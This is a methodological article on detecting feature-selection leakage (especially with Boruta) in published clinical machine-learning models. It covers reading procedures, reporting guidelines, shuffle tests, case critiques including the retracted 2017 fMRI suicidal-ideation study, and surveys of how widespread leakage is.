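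The newer R package bioLeak (Korkmaz, 2026) focuses on preventing and detecting leakage. Its functions re-estimate preprocessing and feature selection in each training fold, tune models in nested loops and check a finished analysis for signs of leakage. Another function compares a leaky analysis with a clean one, which researchers could use to measure how much leakage from Boruta inflates performance in their own data. The package does not yet support nested tuning for survival times.

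With any software, a good test for leakage is to shuffle the outcomes across patients and rerun the whole program. The outer AUC should then average close to 0.5. Ten shuffles are enough to reveal a serious leak. Boruta often confirms no features in shuffled data, so the shuffles also test the rule for empty selections.

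## How to judge a published model

Most readers have only the published paper, and perhaps its supplement and code. These are often enough to tell whether the test patients' outcomes were used to select the features. If they are not, a reader can usually still estimate how much this could have affected the reported performance.

### A reading procedure

1. Find every sentence about how the researchers chose the features. Searching for "Boruta", "lasso", "selected", "univariate" and "p <" usually finds them. Include any screening that the researchers describe as data preparation, such as dropping features that did not differ between patients who died and patients who survived.
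2. Find the sentence on the split or the cross-validation, and note how many patients each part contained.
3. Work out which patients each selection step used.
4. Count the candidate features before any screening, the features kept, and the patients in the smaller outcome group.
5. Look for choices that the researchers made after seeing test scores, such as the algorithm, the number of features or the risk threshold.
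6. Judge each performance figure separately, because one paper can contain both a biased cross-validated AUC and a sound test AUC.

The third step is the hardest because researchers often describe feature selection and data splitting in different paragraphs without saying which came first. Only some of the common descriptions make the order clear.

| What the researchers report | What a reader can conclude |
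|---|---|
| They selected features on the training set only | The test AUC is free of selection bias, but a cross-validated AUC from the same training set may not be |
| They repeated the selection in every fold | The cross-validated AUC is free of selection bias |
| They selected one list of features from a group of patients, then cross-validated models in that group using the list | The cross-validated AUC is biased |
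| They describe Boruta first and the split afterwards, without naming the patients Boruta used | The order is unknown |
| They used nested cross-validation | Nothing about selection, unless another sentence places it inside the outer loop |

The order of paragraphs in a methods section is weak evidence of when researchers selected features, because they usually arrange methods by topic. Published code is much better evidence, because a program runs its steps in a definite order.

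If it is still unclear whether the features were selected before the test set was set aside, readers can use the counts from the fourth step to judge how much this matters. Selecting ten of 30 features on thousands of patients hardly changes the AUC, but selecting ten of 1,000 on 40 patients can give a model with no predictive value an excellent AUC.

### Reporting and risk-of-bias guidelines

Several items in TRIPOD+AI (2024), a reporting guideline for prediction models, help with the procedure above. It recommends that researchers describe how they chose the initial predictors and any pre-selection before model building (item 9a), how they used the data, including any partition (item 12a), and all model-building steps, tuning and internal validation (item 12c). They should also report the number of participants and outcome events in each analysis (item 21) and access to the code (item 18f).

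In the checklist's short wording, none of these items explicitly requires researchers to state which patients' data they used to select features. A paper can therefore appear to satisfy all of them without making clear whether the researchers selected features before or after setting aside the test set.

PROBAST+AI (2025), a tool for judging prediction model studies, has 16 questions on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they evaluated it. Both sets cover participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis. Feature-selection leakage falls under analysis in the evaluation set. Rating development and evaluation separately suits this error because a workflow with leakage can produce a reasonable model with a wrong AUC.

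A rating of "high risk of bias" is not evidence of leakage. Under the guidance for the original PROBAST (2019), reviewers mark a study down if its cross-validation or bootstrap left out variable selection. But they also mark it down if its only internal validation was a single random split, even when the researchers kept the test patients out of every decision.

Outside medicine, readers can use *REFORMS*, a checklist for any field that uses machine learning. Nineteen researchers from computer science, mathematics, social sciences and health research wrote it.

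### A Boruta paper with a stated order

Yang and colleagues, who predicted hypertension in patients with diabetes, state that they split the data before any feature selection. They also chose a random forest over six other algorithms based on its results in the training patients. Feature-selection leakage therefore cannot explain their AUC of 0.89 in the test set or 0.83 at a second centre.

The paper's baseline table is hard to reconcile with its study design. The researchers report that they set each patient's starting point at the date of the diabetes diagnosis and measured the predictors at about that time. The duration of diabetes should therefore be close to zero, but the median in the table is about eight years. Duration is also one of the model's seven predictors. If they measured it years later, the model uses information that a doctor would not have at the starting point. This would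 be a different kind of leakage, which careful feature selection cannot prevent.

The outcome has a similar problem. Yang and colleagues define it as hypertension within three years of the diagnosis, but the median time to hypertension among the patients who developed it was 3.5 years.

The reported predictive values are also inconsistent with the test set, in which 36 of 180 patients developed hypertension. With the reported sensitivity of 85% and specificity of 78%, the model would flag about 31 of these 36 patients and about 32 of the other 144. The positive predictive value would then be about 49%, but Yang and colleagues report 70%. Both this figure and their negative predictive value of 89% would fit a group in which nearly 40% of patients had hypertension, instead of 20%. The reason for the discrepancy is unclear.

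### Two Boruta papers with an unclear order

Ponce, de Andrade and colleagues (2021), in *Development of a prediction score for in-hospital mortality in COVID-19 patients*, studied 870 patients with acute kidney injury, of whom 544 died. In the methods, they describe feature selection with Boruta first and then the split into 697 training and 173 test patients. In the results, they describe the split first and then the removal of features. They started with 44 predictors and dropped seven with many missing values, 17 that were uninformative and two that were collinear. They don't say in either section whether they ran Boruta on all 870 patients or only on the training patients.

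The researchers report following TRIPOD, the predecessor of TRIPOD+AI, but the paper still doesn't make clear whether they selected features before or after setting aside the test set. This doesn't prove leakage, and a reader could probably settle the question from the R code in the supplement.

Even if Boruta used all 870 patients, the effect on the AUC was probably small. If eight of the 18 remaining features together had an AUC of 0.82 and the other ten were the most extreme of 29 noise features, the formula from the earlier calculation gives an inflation of about 0.01. The 95% confidence interval around the reported AUC of 0.823 is much wider, from 0.761 to 0.885.

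Ponce and colleagues did use the test patients for one choice. They compared three algorithms and picked the elastic net, a penalised regression, because its predicted risks best matched the observed risks in the test set. The three AUCs were within 0.01 of each other and the elastic net's was not the highest, so this choice hardly affects the reported AUC. The good match between predicted and observed risks is more likely to be partly luck.

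Cai and Kang (2026), in *Predicting survival of Hodgkin lymphoma using machine learning*, also describe Boruta before the random 70/30 split, but don't state which patients they ran it on. They had 11,259 patients, 2,331 deaths and 16 candidate features, of which Boruta kept 11. With so many deaths and so few candidates, the formula gives an inflation below 0.001, so whether selection came before or after the split hardly matters.

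The exclusion of patients from this study is a greater concern. Cai and Kang started with 47,456 patients and excluded 29,261 (62%) as lost to follow-up. They also excluded patients who survived less than three months, although one of their aims was to predict survival at one year. Both exclusions depend on what happened after diagnosis, so the test patients do not represent the newly diagnosed patients for whom a doctor would use the model.

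### Boruta before nested cross-validation

The third paper with a problem is a preprint on myasthenia gravis, an autoimmune disease that weakens the muscles. In *Proteomic and Machine Learning Analysis Predicts Treatment Response Signatures in Myasthenia Gravis*, Gilbert, Cheema and colleagues (2025) measured 1,210 proteins in blood samples from a clinical trial to predict which patients would improve within six months. They separately analysed the 41 patients who took prednisone alone and the 45 who also had their thymus removed.

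The paper reports that Boruta, run within each treatment group, selected 38 proteins for the prednisone group and 45 for the surgery group. A second round reduced these to 7 and 17. The researchers then used the two fixed lists in a five-fold nested cross-validation of eight algorithms. The best AUC was 0.91 in the prednisone group, with a random forest, and 0.99 in the surgery group, with boosted trees.

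Gilbert and colleagues tuned their models in the inner loop of nested cross-validation, which they describe as "ensuring unbiased performance estimates". That prevents bias from the tuning, but they mention no patients left out of either round of Boruta, and they report a single list of proteins for each group. As described, they had already used data from every patient in the outer folds to choose the proteins, so both AUCs are too high.

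The bias could be large enough to explain the results completely. About 30% of the patients did not improve. If this share was the same in both groups and none of the 1,210 proteins was related to improvement, keeping the seven most extreme proteins would give an expected AUC of about 0.96, and keeping 17 would give about 0.99. These figures are approximate because they come from the formula in the earlier calculation, but they show that the reported AUCs of 0.91 and 0.99 are weak evidence that the proteins are related to improvement.

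Some evidence suggests that not all of the proteins are noise. In the first round, Boruta kept 3% to 4% of them, whereas in simulations with thousands of noise features it kept about 0.1%. Real associations could explain the higher rate, but so could correlations between proteins or the way the researchers combined the results of 100 iterations.

The second round of Boruta does not independently confirm the first, because it used the same patients. To get a sound estimate, the researchers would have to repeat both rounds in each outer training set of about 33 or 36 patients. They acknowledge that the samples are small and that the findings need validation in other patients. Their cross-validation code is public, so anyone with the protein data should be able to add the selection step easily.

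### Rerunning the analysis with selection inside

A reader with access to the data can measure the inflation by running the analysis twice on the same random splits, once selecting features using all patients and once using only the training patients. The settings for Boruta and the model should be the same both times.

Using the same splits for both AUCs matters because an unusually easy test set raises both, and subtracting one from the other largely removes this variation. A small study needs more than one split. Twenty or more give a more stable average, but because they all come from the same patients, they cannot be used to estimate how much the inflation would vary in another sample.

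If the average AUC is nearly the same whether features are selected before or after the test set is set aside, the original result stands. Otherwise, the AUC from selecting features afterwards, using only the remaining data, should replace the published one. A reader without the data can ask the researchers for this comparison, which needs only a small change to their program.

### Shuffling the outcomes before selection

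The second check is the shuffle test mentioned at the end of the previous section. It does not require a correct version of the analysis.

1. Shuffle the outcomes across patients in the original data, before any step that uses them.
2. Run the whole program, including screening, Boruta, splitting, tuning and testing.
3. Record the test AUC.
4. Repeat with new shuffles and average the AUCs.

An average well above 0.5 reveals a leak, because no model can predict a shuffled outcome in new patients.

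The shuffle has to come before feature selection. The table shows the expected test AUC in example A of the earlier calculation, where a researcher keeps 10 of 1,000 features in a study of 200 patients.

| When the researcher shuffles | Selection on all patients | Selection on training patients only |
|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| After selection | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the outcomes are shuffled before feature selection, the leaky program picks features that happen to match the shuffled outcomes across all 200 patients, including the test patients, so the AUC rises. If the outcomes are shuffled after selection, the ten features were chosen to match the original outcomes and have no special relation to the shuffled ones in either the training or the test patients, so the leaky program passes the check.

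Researchers often report a permutation test, in which they compare their model's AUC with the AUCs obtained after shuffling the outcome labels many times. If they select the features before shuffling and keep them fixed, the shuffled AUCs centre on 0.5 and the inflated AUC appears highly significant, which can make a leaky result look more convincing. The p-value is valid only if they repeat the selection after every shuffle.

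The number of shuffles needed depends on the test set. With seven deaths and 53 survivors, as in the leptospirosis study, the AUC of a useless model has a standard deviation of about 0.12. Averaging over 20 shuffles reduces the standard error to about 0.026, and averaging over 100 reduces it to 0.012.

A leak can be missed if Boruta confirms no features in some of the shuffles. Suppose that, in a study of this size, Boruta confirms two noise features in half the shuffles and none in the other half. With a leaky program, the expected AUC is about 0.65 in the shuffles with two confirmed features. If the program assigns an AUC of 0.5 to the others, the overall average is only about 0.57. It helps to look separately at the shuffles in which Boruta confirmed at least one feature.

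If patients have several records, the researcher should shuffle the outcomes by patient, so that all of a patient's records receive the same new outcome. This also detects a program that puts one person's records in both the training and test sets, because the model can still recognise that person and so predict the shuffled outcome. Shuffling the outcomes by record would hide this problem.

Rerunning the program on shuffled outcomes tests only the steps that the program repeats. It cannot detect that someone chose the candidate features earlier by looking at the real outcomes, or that the researcher tried ten models and deleted the code for nine. It also misses features that reveal the outcome, such as a drug that doctors prescribe only after the diagnosis, because shuffling breaks the link between those features and the outcome too. The shuffled AUC does not measure the inflation in the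 real analysis, which is usually smaller when the data contain real signal.

### The retracted study of suicidal thoughts

In 2017, Just and colleagues reported that they could use brain scans to identify young adults with suicidal thoughts with 91% accuracy. They scanned 17 people with such thoughts and 17 without while the participants thought about 30 words, such as "death" and "carefree". They tested their classifier with leave-one-out cross-validation.

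The final classifier used only six of the 30 words and five of about 25 brain regions. In *A critical reappraisal of predicting suicidal ideation using fMRI*, Verstynen and Körding (2021) concluded that a stepwise search had chosen these words and regions because they separated the two groups well, using data from all 34 people. Each person tested in the cross-validation had therefore already helped to choose the features. The original study had left the test person out of an earlier step, which identified regions that responded consistently to the words, but this did not prevent leakage in the later search.

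An accuracy of 91% means 31 correct answers out of 34. Someone guessing at random would do this well about four times in ten million attempts, but that calculation applies only if the features were fixed in advance. There are about 12 billion ways to choose six of 30 words, two of the 11 regions from one group and three of the 14 from the other. A stepwise search tries only a small part of these combinations, but it moves towards those that fit the sample best.

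Verstynen and Körding reran the analysis with the data and code that the researchers had shared.

| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The words and regions from the original study | 91% |
| All words, original regions | 59% |
| Original words, all regions | 65% |
| All words and all regions | 41% |
| Words and regions from a new stepwise search | 32% |

The 41% comes from the only version without the suspect selection. It is 14 correct predictions out of 34, and random guessing would often do as badly, although Verstynen and Körding describe it as well below chance. Leave-one-out cross-validation also tends to push accuracy slightly below 50% when there is no signal, for the reason given in the previous section.

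Leakage may not explain the whole gap between 91% and 41%, because using every word and region also gives the classifier many more features, which could make it less accurate even if some of them carry real signal. The 32% is also hard to interpret. The new search used all 34 people too, so its accuracy should have been inflated. The new search probably also differed from the original, which Verstynen and Körding had to reconstruct because the researchers had not shared all their code.

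The researchers selected features using all 34 people because they considered the sample too small for an unbiased selection and saw no other way to find one consistent set. But cross-validation doesn't require one consistent set. Repeating the search in each training set of 33 people would have given up to 34 different feature lists and a direct estimate of how much selecting features on everyone had inflated the model's performance.

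The original study's additional test was only partly independent. The researchers applied the finished classifier to 21 other people with suicidal thoughts, whose scans had been too noisy for the main analysis, and it identified 17 of them. But the comparison group was the same 17 controls as before. The test therefore could not show whether the classifier would recognise new people without suicidal thoughts, or rule out that it tended to put noisy scans in the suicidal group.

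The correction took years. According to Retraction Watch's *High-profile paper that used AI to identify suicide risk from brain scans*, Körding wrote to the researchers about a possible leak in April 2020, and he and Verstynen submitted the critique to the journal that summer. Meanwhile, another group criticised the small sample and how the researchers had developed the model. Just, Cherkassky and Brent (2021) published a response to that group, in which they defended their work but acknowledged the limits of the sample size.

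The researchers also wrote a reply to Verstynen and Körding, but the journal never published it. While revising the reply, they confirmed that their method was flawed. In their *Retraction Note* (2023), they explained that the stepwise method had overestimated the accuracy because "the features of the classifier were tuned to that particular dataset". Simon Eickhoff, one of the earlier critics, told Retraction Watch that it would have been better to keep the article online alongside the critiques. The paper has been influential despite its flaw, with 254 citations according to Apicella and colleagues.

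The team later published a larger study, *Neural Representations of Death-Related Concepts Identify Conceptual Alteration of Self* (Just, Mason and colleagues, 2026). Dolan (2026) reports in *How “mindreading” AI detects hidden suicidal thoughts* that it included 89 young adults with suicidal thoughts and 65 without. This time the researchers focused on brain regions that earlier studies had linked to thinking about oneself. Accuracy was between 57% and 61%.

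Dolan describes this accuracy as moderate but reliable. But if it is simply the share of people classified correctly, it is hardly better than assigning everyone to the larger group, which would be right 58% of the time. The new study used different words and regions, so it did not directly test the 2017 classifier, but it suggests that any real signal is far weaker than 91% accuracy implied. The researchers also excluded another 77 people whose attention had wandered in the scanner, so the accuracy might be lower among everyone who takes the test.

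### How common the error is

The largest count of affected papers covers every kind of leakage. On the website for *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan have continued the list from their 2023 article. By May 2024, 41 publications had identified 648 affected papers in 30 fields, up from 294 papers in the article. The increase does not show that leakage became more common, because the total grows whenever someone reviews another field.

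The total also has no denominator, so it doesn't give an error rate, though some of the individual reviews do. The table combines figures from the 2022 preprint of *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* with those from three other reviews.

| Field | Papers reviewed | Papers affected | What the reviewers counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis of ADHD from brain scans | 69 | 11 (15.9%) | Circular analysis, including leaky feature selection |
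| Epilepsy markers in routine EEG | 15 that selected features | 15 | Use of test data in feature selection |
| Genomics | 41 | 23 | Leakage and other pitfalls |
| Medicine (one review) | 24 | 21 | Leakage and other pitfalls |
| Radiology | 62 | 62 | Leakage and other pitfalls |
| Alzheimer's disease from brain scans | 32 | More than half | Possible leakage of several kinds |

The ADHD review by Pulini, Kerr and colleagues (2019) separates proven errors from missing information. It found that 11 studies (16%) had circular analysis, nine others lacked an independent test set, and another eight gave too little detail to judge. If those eight also had circular analysis, the share would rise to 28%. A reviewer who counts unclear papers as errors can therefore report a much higher rate from the same literature.

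The rows of the table are not comparable. The radiology reviewers counted several kinds of flaws, so the figure of 62 out of 62 does not mean that all the studies used test patients to select features. The Alzheimer's review, which Apicella and colleagues cite, covered neural networks trained on images. In such studies, leakage often comes from putting scans of the same patient in both the training and test sets.

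Apicella and colleagues also describe an automated search that detected leakage in about 30% of 100,000 publicly available programs. They caution that some of the flagged code may be legitimate, because such a search identifies suspicious patterns regardless of the program's purpose.

None of these counts gives the error rate for Boruta or for models based on ordinary health records. They range from 16% to 100% mostly because the fields differ and the reviewers counted different things. Still, they show that the error is common enough to justify checking whether features were selected before the data were split in every paper, including those in well-known journals.
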